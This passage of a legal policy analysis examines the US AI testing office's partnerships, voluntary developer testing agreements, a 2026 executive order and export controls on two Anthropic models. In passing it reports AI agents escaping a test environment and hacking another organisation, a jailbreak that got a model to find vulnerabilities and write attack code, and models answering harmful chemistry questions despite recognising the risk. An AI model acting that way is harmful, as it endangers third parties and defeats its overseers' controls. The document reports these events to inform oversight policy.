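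Scale also has a possible conflict of interest because Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a 49 percent stake in the company in June 2025. Section 3710a requires agencies to review the conflict-of-interest rules for their own employees, but it does not cover a partner's financial interest in the products it tests. The government's role in setting the scope of the tests reduces the risk somewhat, though less than if the government ran the tests itself.

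#### What the benchmark found

The questions cover realistic laboratory work, such as synthesis and purification, in which the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone with harmful aims. Models answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32 percent to about 48 percent with help from a language model.

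This is a large improvement but limited evidence about the risk of chemical weapons. The participants already had training in chemistry, so a complete beginner might gain more or less. Answering a written question is also much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure. The participants with assistance scored about the same as the average model did alone. If the questions were comparable, many participants may simply have relied on the model's answers.

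The findings on refusals seem more useful to developers. Models often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers did not see the pattern they would expect, in which models refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit low. Models also differed considerably from human experts on how serious a risk each question posed.

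#### Publication and ownership

Scale published these results about four months after the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments. The confidentiality rules in section 3710a restrict what the government discloses but do not stop a partner from releasing its own findings, although a particular agreement might. Joint research may therefore make some test results public when CAISI cannot publish them itself.

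The questions are more sensitive than the results. Fenkell told FedScoop that the data is "held out", meaning developers cannot use it to train their models. The rules on inventions do little to settle who controls the questions, because a list of questions is not normally patentable. Scale would usually own the copyright in anything its staff wrote, so NIST's right to keep using the benchmark after the partnership ends would depend on the agreement.

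#### How durable the agreement was

The agreement lasted through two renamings of the office and several changes of leadership, but Scale signed it under the Trump administration, so it has not yet been through a change of president. Testing for chemical weapons risks remained part of the office's mission under both later names. The consortium is better evidence of durability because it began under President Biden and survived, though with new aims and after what seems to have been a long quiet period.

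Section 3710a sets no minimum length for a CRADA and does not require NIST to keep contributing staff. CRADAs also commonly let either side leave with written notice. A future director or Scale could end their work together without approval from Congress.

### OpenMined

CAISI's March 2026 agreement with OpenMined is also a CRADA. OpenMined develops software for analysing data that its owner does not want to hand over. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. NIST plans to use the research in voluntary standards and in guidance on measuring effects such as gains in worker productivity.

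With a benchmark like DualChem, a developer may not want to give the office a copy of its model, and the office may not want the developer to see the benchmark's questions. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets an owner keep data on its own computers, approve particular calculations and release only the results. The office might use a similar arrangement to score a model without either side handing over everything it wanted to protect.

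Section 3710a protects a company's secrets only under a CRADA, and only after NIST has received them. OpenMined's methods could reduce how much information NIST needs to receive, which might persuade a developer to cooperate even if it does not trust the government to keep its secrets.

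## Testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

The office tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST has the power to make these agreements because section 22A covers both the testing and the related contracts. The arrangement is weak because it depends on the companies' continued consent. Nothing public shows that any of the five has promised to hand over a particular model, and a company that withdrew would probably break no law.

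### The August 2024 agreements

The institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to work together that usually creates no enforceable duties. Each memorandum set up a "framework" for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce the models' risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

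The agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive models, which is looser than a duty on the companies to supply them. NIST did not say which models count as major, how long before release access would begin, or whether the institute would get a copy of the weights or only a connection to the company's servers. These details largely determine what a test can find. For example, testers with three days can do little more than run questions they prepared beforehand, while several weeks would let them try many ways of drawing out a dangerous ability.

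NIST wrote that the evaluations would build on Executive Order 14110 and the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the Biden administration. The order did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to sign the agreements, which remained in effect after it was revoked.

California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that breaking the California law would bring penalties, unlike breaking a voluntary memorandum. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement and said it was important for this to happen "at the national level". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later.

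#### What outsiders can learn about the terms

Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements, and the two known records requests on related subjects did not ask for it. In April 2024, four months before the first developer agreements, Feathers asked NIST for papers from the research consortium's meetings (*AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, 2024), and NIST released some documents.

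In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, asked for the institute's messages to consortium members and its other documents, but only those containing terms such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias". The request (ADF, 2025) would therefore cover a developer agreement only if the agreement used one of those terms.

A request for the agreements themselves might succeed in part. An agency may withhold a company's secrets, but it must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from them.

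### The May 2026 agreements

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and other research. Secretary Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements, which remained memoranda of understanding. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST did not say what kind of document the three new companies had signed. It was probably also a memorandum, since NIST tends to say when it uses a CRADA, as it did two months earlier in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

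Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work under its agreement would include testing the company's frontier models, assessing safeguards and reducing "national security and large-scale public safety risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. That is somewhat broader than the national security testing in the title of NIST's announcement. Microsoft made a similar agreement with the British institute.

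Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier developer was now taking part in the testing. This is an overstatement, because Meta also develops advanced models and NIST named no agreement with it.

#### Testing without safeguards and in classified settings

Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks an ordinary commercial model how to make a nerve agent, the model will usually refuse. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could answer without it. With the safeguard removed, testers can measure what someone could obtain by defeating it or by stealing the model.

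The agreements also support testing in classified settings. To find out whether a model can reproduce secret weapons information, testers need to compare its answers with the secret information, which they cannot enter into a company's ordinary servers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only the government can adequately measure whether models know classified information and might leak it (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

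Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. They also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

### The deleted announcement

The announcement stayed online for less than a week. It was gone by the afternoon of Monday 11 May, and its link later led to CAISI's main site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

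Accounts differ on the reason for the removal. Gold's sources said the White House asked for it and told CAISI that the announcement would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, staff received no reason for the instruction. Both accounts could be true if the explanation reached only CAISI's managers. The Next Web also described a struggle among the Commerce Department, national security officials who wanted intelligence agencies to do the testing, and aides who opposed regulation.

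NIST had already emailed the announcement to its subscribers, so the text remained public after the deletion and can be used to check later reports. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* said the page had listed cyberattacks and military misuse among the subjects of the tests, but NIST's text referred only to national security capabilities and risks in general.

The available evidence suggests that all five agreements continued after the web page was deleted. The deletion alone would not have ended them. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. Gold later referred to CAISI's "existing agreements", and Reuters reported in October that CAISI had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. None of these reports confirms that a particular company has supplied a model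 since May, so there is stronger evidence that the testing programme continued than that each agreement did.

Who manages the agreements may be changing. According to the October report, which Reuters attributed to The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the office. After such a move, the companies could end up dealing mainly with the White House, although their agreements are with part of NIST.

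### What the evaluations have produced

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements if all of them took place under the agreements. Some covered advanced models that developers had still not released, but others seem to have taken place after release, so the number of pre-deployment tests is smaller or at least uncertain.

Few of the test results are public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biology, cybersecurity and software development.

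In September 2025 NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved the security of their systems as a result of work by CAISI and the British institute. According to an OpenAI blog post, for example, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and showed that a skilled attacker could combine them to control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, though no law required it to.

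### The legal questions

#### Do the terms bind anyone?

A contract with the federal government requires an offer and acceptance, an exchange of something of value, an intention on both sides to be bound, and an official with authority to commit the government. A document's title does not settle whether it meets these requirements. A statement that the parties "intend to collaborate" on testing would normally not be a contract, because it does not show that they intend to be bound.

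Some clauses may bind the parties even if most do not. Suppose a memorandum states that the company plans to share its major models, and that NIST "shall not" disclose what it learns from them. A court would be more likely to enforce the nondisclosure promise than the plan to share, because the promise is definite and the company relied on it when handing over its models.

Even a binding promise of access would not help NIST much. The usual remedy for breach of contract is money, and damages for a test that never took place would be hard to calculate. A court might in theory order the company to provide access, but courts are reluctant to force parties to cooperate on research.

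#### May NIST accept free access?

The ban on voluntary services is only a small obstacle if the developer agrees beforehand to charge nothing. GAO accepted no-cost contracts for event planning on that basis in 2007, and a memorandum stating that each side bears its own costs would work in much the same way.

The other concern is that free access to models might supplement NIST's budget without permission from Congress. NIST has a good answer in section 272(c)(7), which lets it accept donated equipment, cash and research associates from industry. Temporary access to a model may not count as "equipment", but a testing laboratory needs samples, and receiving something to test is different from receiving help with the laboratory's expenses.

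Larger gifts would raise more doubt. If a developer gave the office, for example, $2 million in computing credits and the office used them to test a competitor's model, the credits would work like a donation of money. NIST might still be allowed to accept them, but it should do so openly, under its power to take donations or under a CRADA. It would also have to consider whether the gift could influence its findings.

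#### How are trade secrets protected?

Even without a CRADA, two general laws protect much of what a company supplies. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company from mandatory disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information can qualify if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal such information without legal authority.

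NIST's own test results are less protected from disclosure. The exemption covers information that NIST obtains from a company, and it does not clearly cover a score that NIST's staff produce. NIST could argue that a detailed score would reveal how the model works, or that another exemption applies, such as the one for classified information. If those arguments failed, a journalist might have a reasonable claim to the score. Agencies normally tell a company before they release information it marked as confidential, and the company can sue to stop them.

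Developers have to rely on these protections outside NIST too, because evaluators from several agencies may see the results. Sharing results with the British institute needs particular care, because American disclosure rules do not bind British officials. A careful developer would approve each outside recipient in writing.

#### Who is liable if a model does harm during a test?

According to Gold, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organization's computers. OpenAI was running that test itself, but a government test could go wrong in a similar way.

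If CAISI ran a model without safeguards on its own machines and the model damaged a hospital's computer system, the hospital could seek compensation from the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act for the testers' negligence. It generally could not sue the testers personally. The act excludes claims based on decisions that involve policy judgment. That exclusion would probably cover the choice to test without safeguards, but probably not forgetting to disconnect the machine from the internet when NIST's written procedures required it.

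If the same test ran on the developer's servers, the hospital would be more likely to sue the developer under state law. NIST could not promise to cover all the developer's losses, because an agency may not take on an unlimited debt that Congress has not funded (31 U.S.C. 1341). A developer worried about this risk would need insurance or tighter limits on the test.

Liability after release would fall mainly on the developer. The office does not approve models, so a developer cannot treat a completed test as a licence. It might still offer the test in court as evidence that it took reasonable care.

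### A developer withdraws a week before release

Suppose a developer gives CAISI access to a new model on 1 February and plans to release it on 22 February, but ends the access on 15 February. By then, CAISI has finished its cybersecurity tests but has not started those on biological weapons.

CAISSI cannot demand the model back, fine the company or delay the release. The memorandum probably allows either side to leave, and a lawsuit would achieve nothing within a week. Another part of the Commerce Department might have a relevant power, such as the export controls it applied to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. But CAISSI does not hold those powers, and they have their own legal conditions.

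The office still has several options:

- It can keep and analyse the cybersecurity results, unless the memorandum requires it to delete them.

- It can warn the company about any flaws, and it can tell other agencies what it found if the confidentiality terms allow this.

- It can buy ordinary access on 22 February and test the public version. That version will have its safeguards on, and the company's terms of service may forbid some tests or let the company close the account.

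- It can advise agencies that are thinking of buying the model that its testing was incomplete.

If the developer releases the weights, CAISI can download the model and study it without further permission. Its testers could also try to remove the safeguards themselves. But most of the leading American models are available only through their developers' servers, so the biological tests would probably take place late and in a weaker form.

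CAISSI could also announce that the company had withdrawn. The withdrawal is unlikely to be a trade secret, though the memorandum might restrict public statements. The administration's halt to published assessments is a more immediate obstacle, because officials who do not want test results published may not want a withdrawal announced either.

Something similar may have happened in Britain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The British institute has far more money and staff than CAISI, so a larger budget would not by itself guarantee access.

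### Does voluntary access suffice?

Ball and Frazier argue that it can, as long as the government's aim is to prepare for new cyber threats. Developers may know what a model can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against it, and small businesses and local governments often lack the skills to respond quickly. The two or three weeks of testing that Ball and Frazier propose would give these defenders time to prepare.

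They think companies would agree to federal testing out of self-interest. Their example is a model with strong hacking abilities that comes out days before the November elections. If the company had avoided testing, the press and losing candidates might blame it for any attack on election systems. A short testing period would also burden companies less than a compulsory review. In return, the government would have to protect what it learned, or companies would conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

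The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, supports the voluntary approach for another reason. It fears that officials with the power to hold back a model would use that power to win political concessions, for example by making a developer explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy.

Some evidence supports Ball and Frazier. Five large developers signed agreements though no law required them to, and the response to the flaws in ChatGPT Agent shows that a company may act quickly on testers' findings. But fixing a security flaw protects the company's own customers. Self-interest is less dependable when testers find that a model is unusually good at designing pathogens, because acting on that finding might mean a long delay and lost sales.

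Their plan has two other weaknesses. Companies will accept voluntary testing to avoid compulsory review only if compulsory review is a real possibility. Ball and Frazier doubt that the president has the power to impose it, so the threat has to come from Congress. The emergency help in their plan also requires a "specific significant incident" to be imminent. They believe that the mass release of a dangerous model would probably qualify, but when a model makes many unknown attacks easier, no specific attack can be identified.

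By contrast, the think tank Third Way argues in *Check Before Launch* that Congress should make review compulsory for the most powerful models and bar the release of any that fail. It accepts that most developers cooperate but calls voluntary review "not a durable solution", partly because CAISI's budget is so small.

Transformer argues that the office's findings carry little weight. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on them. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, received a briefing on the model's abilities. Yet the evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, which reflected a contest among senior officials and business leaders. CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.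 The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the June 2026 order's early-access scheme covers.

Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum on the Defense Production Act, was milder. He told Transformer that the United States should be able to do what the British institute does, because the leading developers are American. He thought Congress might do nothing until "some scary thing happens" and interest in strengthening the office suddenly rises.

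Transformer also compared the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Those for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This may suggest that CAISI found fewer, but it may have reported problems privately or in classified form. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd called NIST's experts a trusted resource for American developers and asked the White House to let CAISI continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

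The developers can now also choose other evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent testing firms, whose access the companies can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role that leaves for government testing. One role is classified work, which a private firm could do only with the government's help.

Voluntary access has therefore been enough to start a useful testing programme, but it does not guarantee that CAISI sees every important model. A law requiring access would fix that, but would do little to address Transformer's complaint. In the Anthropic case, CAISI apparently had the model and its department had the power to act, but the officials who made the decision seem to have paid little attention to the tests.

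## National security testing and the 2026 export controls

The office tests AI models for national security risks alongside agencies that have more money, secret information and legal power than NIST. Its role comes from instructions by presidents and Commerce Secretaries, and later instructions have divided that role. In June 2026 President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military and intelligence networks, in charge of deciding which models need special handling because of their hacking abilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models under a law that NIST has no power to apply.

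### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. Such a memorandum works much like an executive order, but the president need not publish it. This one had a classified annex.

The memorandum made the institute the government's main contact for developers willing to have their models tested. By 22 April 2025, the institute had to:

- try to test at least two frontier models before their release for abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons;

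- give developers guidance on testing models and managing their risks;

- develop or recommend benchmarks for abilities such as scientific reasoning and writing code.

The institute also had to report its findings to the president at least once a year. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer.

President Biden assigned the institute only unclassified testing. He gave the NSA 120 days to prepare classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Department of Energy the same time to prepare tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Testing was therefore already divided between NIST and the agencies that handle classified work before the Trump administration made its changes.

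It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a review of all the Biden administration's national security memoranda, with recommendations on which to rescind due within 45 days. There appears to be no public notice rescinding this one, but he could have rescinded it in a classified document.

The answer matters little for most of the office's work, because Section 22A covers the testing and Secretary Lutnick separately made CAISI industry's main contact in June 2025. It matters more for the yearly report to the president, which seems to have no other legal basis.

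### TRAINS and the General Services Administration

The Commerce Department announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. The institute chaired the group, whose first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten national laboratories) and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health.

These agencies have expertise that NIST lacks. For example, a general software tester may be unable to tell whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, but a weapons chemist at a national laboratory can, and may also know which details are secret.

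No statute names TRAINS, and it has no powers of its own. Each member agency contributes under its own authority and could withdraw without congressional approval.

CAISI's March 2026 memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA) could give the office a different kind of influence, through government purchasing. The government can set conditions on what it buys, even if no law regulates the product. For instance, GSA could decline to buy a model until the developer let CAISI test it. The developer could legally refuse, but would lose the sale.

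Such a condition would have to relate to the government's needs as a buyer, and it would not apply to a model that the developer did not want to sell to the government. It is not publicly known whether any GSA contract contains one.

### Sharing staff, money and classified systems

Section 272 lets NIST cooperate with other agencies, but other laws govern who pays. Under the Economy Act (31 U.S.C. 1535), one agency may buy goods or services from another if it has money available and could not get them as cheaply or conveniently from a private supplier.

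If the Department of Energy pays NIST $800,000 to build a test of chemistry skills, the money keeps the purpose and time limit that Congress attached to it. Energy therefore cannot pay NIST for work outside the department's own appropriation. NIST must also do the work, or commit the money to it, before the appropriation expires.

Annual appropriations acts also forbid agencies to pool money for a council, committee or similar body unless a statute specifically permits it. The members of TRAINS can each pay for their own experts, but they could not create a joint TRAINS budget.

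An agency that borrows another agency's employee must normally reimburse the salary, because otherwise the lender would be spending its appropriation on someone else's work. In 1985, GAO allowed exceptions where the work also serves the lender's purposes or costs almost nothing. The NSA could therefore probably lend NIST a specialist without charge to test whether a model can break into military networks. NIST would have to reimburse the NSA if the specialist spent six months writing NIST's guidance on office chatbots.

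Executive Order 13526 sets most of the rules for access to classified information. A person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", which the agency holding the information usually judges. The Atomic Energy Act adds rules for nuclear weapons data. Evaluators must also work on computers approved for the material.

NIST's staff can meet these conditions, but no statute entitles the office to another agency's secrets or machines. An agency could exclude the office from a test by withholding the data. The same rules can keep a developer from learning the details of a test of its own model if its engineers have no clearance.

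NIST's statutory power to write computer security standards for the government has also long excluded national security systems, such as those that carry intelligence or control weapons. The NSA is the lead agency for protecting those systems.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which BillTrack50 lists as Executive Order 14409, does not mention CAISI. It names NIST once, in section 3, as an agency to consult through the Secretary of Commerce.

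| Task | Who is responsible | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified benchmarks for hacking abilities | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consulted |
| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | The director of the NSA | Not named |
| Design the voluntary early-access scheme | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers | Consulted |
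| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, consulting the NSA and CISA | Not named |

The second row matters most for the office. Before designating a model, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The director may also consult NIST but does not have to.

Under the early-access scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they could include a hospital network or a bank. The developer could wait longer still before releasing the model to the public.

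The benchmarks and the designation concern only cyber capabilities, so the order does not change the office's work on biological and chemical weapons. In cybersecurity, the NSA had already been responsible for classified tests since 2024. The main change was that models would now qualify for early government access based on the NSA's findings.

#### What changed from the draft

President Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in industry wanted 14.

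The draft also provided for consultation directly with the director of NIST, but the signed order placed the Secretary of Commerce above the director. This change matches the wording of section 272 and has little legal effect, but it gives the Secretary a clearer say in what NIST tells the other agencies.

#### The clause on licensing

Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the early-access scheme as authority to block a release.

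The clause limits only how officials may read section 3. It does not prohibit licences under other laws, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by statute. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export-control powers ten days later without violating the order.

Lawyers also expected companies to face some pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, noted that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that a company that does so might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) called the scheme voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it.

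Breaking Defense (2026) went further and reported that companies could not opt out of NSA oversight. That is true of the benchmarking process, since the NSA can test any model it can obtain, but the order gives it no way to obtain an unreleased model from an unwilling developer.

### How the administration carried out the order

The scheme began to affect model releases before it had written rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that on 26 June a developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. This was evidently OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

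The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. They met the deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, though the main AI companies had not yet seen the details. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that went to Washington on 4 August to review it. Fortune (2026) called the document they reviewed a draft and reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

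The White House's testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and remained so in mid-October. A company outside the briefings would therefore not know the terms when deciding whether to join.

The framework's secrecy limits how the government can use it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that should have published a rule but didn't generally cannot enforce it against someone who had no actual notice of it. This is not a problem while the framework is voluntary, but it would become one if the government made compliance mandatory and kept the framework secret.

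### The Mythos and Fable export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack.

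#### What Commerce ordered

Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model to a foreign person, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

The letter took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

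Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation under which Commerce can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

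He used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security noted that Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

#### Why the controls ended

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organizations on a list use Mythos again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

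The official explanation was that Anthropic had reduced the risk. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security problems proactively.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for joint research.

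The company made these promises just after the government had restricted its main products, so calling them purely voluntary would be misleading. The promises are also not known to be enforceable.

Whether the jailbreak justified the controls is disputed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If accurate, this is strong evidence that Fable posed no special danger, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result.

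#### What CAISI's tests contributed

Amazon's report prompted the controls. CAISI had tested the model a few days before it went offline, but its tests do not appear to have been the cause. The following Monday, CAISI's head, Chris Fall, met Anthropic and administration officials for technical discussions.

CAISI had a clearer role in the restoration. Anthropic said CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing assessments by then, so there is no public report to check this against. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so CAISI's opinion of the old ones does not by itself show that Amazon was wrong.

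Political pressure may have mattered as much as the tests. Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. CAISI's findings may have given officials a technical reason for a decision they already wanted to make.

### Why an export-control letter can compel

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports and makes it unlawful to export without a required licence, whereas the NIST Act does not forbid a company to release an untested model. A person who willfully violates the export control act can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. The civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

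The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, answers to the same Secretary as NIST, but the Secretary cannot use the NIST Act to impose a licence or to give CAISI that power. CAISI can give BIS a technical opinion, and BIS must then find its own legal ground for acting. (This power also goes well beyond section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which concerns information.)

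The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. Commerce therefore generally does not have to invite public comment before imposing a control. A company can still argue in court that the department clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that a decision was unreasonable.

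The closeness of the two offices could discourage voluntary testing, because a developer that shows CAISI a dangerous ability is also showing it to the department that can restrict the model. Secretary Lutnick did not need CAISI's results in June, but the next developer may still ask for a written limit on who can see its results.

### Objections to controlling a model this way

Much of the legal dispute concerns whether using a model counts as exporting it. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle works for Anthropic and opens the file containing Fable's weights, Commerce can plausibly treat that as a deemed export to Canada, because she receives the technology itself. If she instead works for a bank and asks Fable to correct some code, she receives the model's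 answer but not its weights.

BIS had treated similar uses of cloud software as outside its controls. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS distinguished potential access to technology from a release that actually reveals it.

Commerce could answer that repeated access reveals a great deal about a model, because someone could train another model on a very large number of its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which is possible but does not make ordinary use of the program a deemed export. In any case, the concern about distillation would support limits on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

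Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also rely on export rules covering information necessary to develop or use controlled items, since an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. This is a reasonable basis for restricting certain answers, but a poor fit for the June letter, which covered the whole model, because most of what Fable produced had nothing to do with hacking.

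The two grounds Lutnick cited also have problems. The regulation on military intelligence covers particular countries and uses, but he applied it to foreign persons everywhere. The risk that Russian intelligence might use a model is not a reason to require a licence for a Canadian law firm.

The statute on emerging technologies expressly permits interim controls by letter, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes interagency review and public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process, who had carried out the technical tests, and whether other models had the same abilities. If Commerce did not identify Fable's technology through that process, this would be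 among the more serious objections to Commerce's letter.

Two other objections are weaker. Harvard Law Review mentions an exemption for widely disseminated software, but Anthropic had distributed access to Fable, not the software itself. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. A model on a company's own servers has something close to a physical chokepoint, as Anthropic showed by disabling Fable within hours. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, which users can copy.

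Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. They infer that Commerce did not already have this power. The bill gives their view some support, but Congress sometimes passes bills to settle doubts about existing law, and a bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what that law means.

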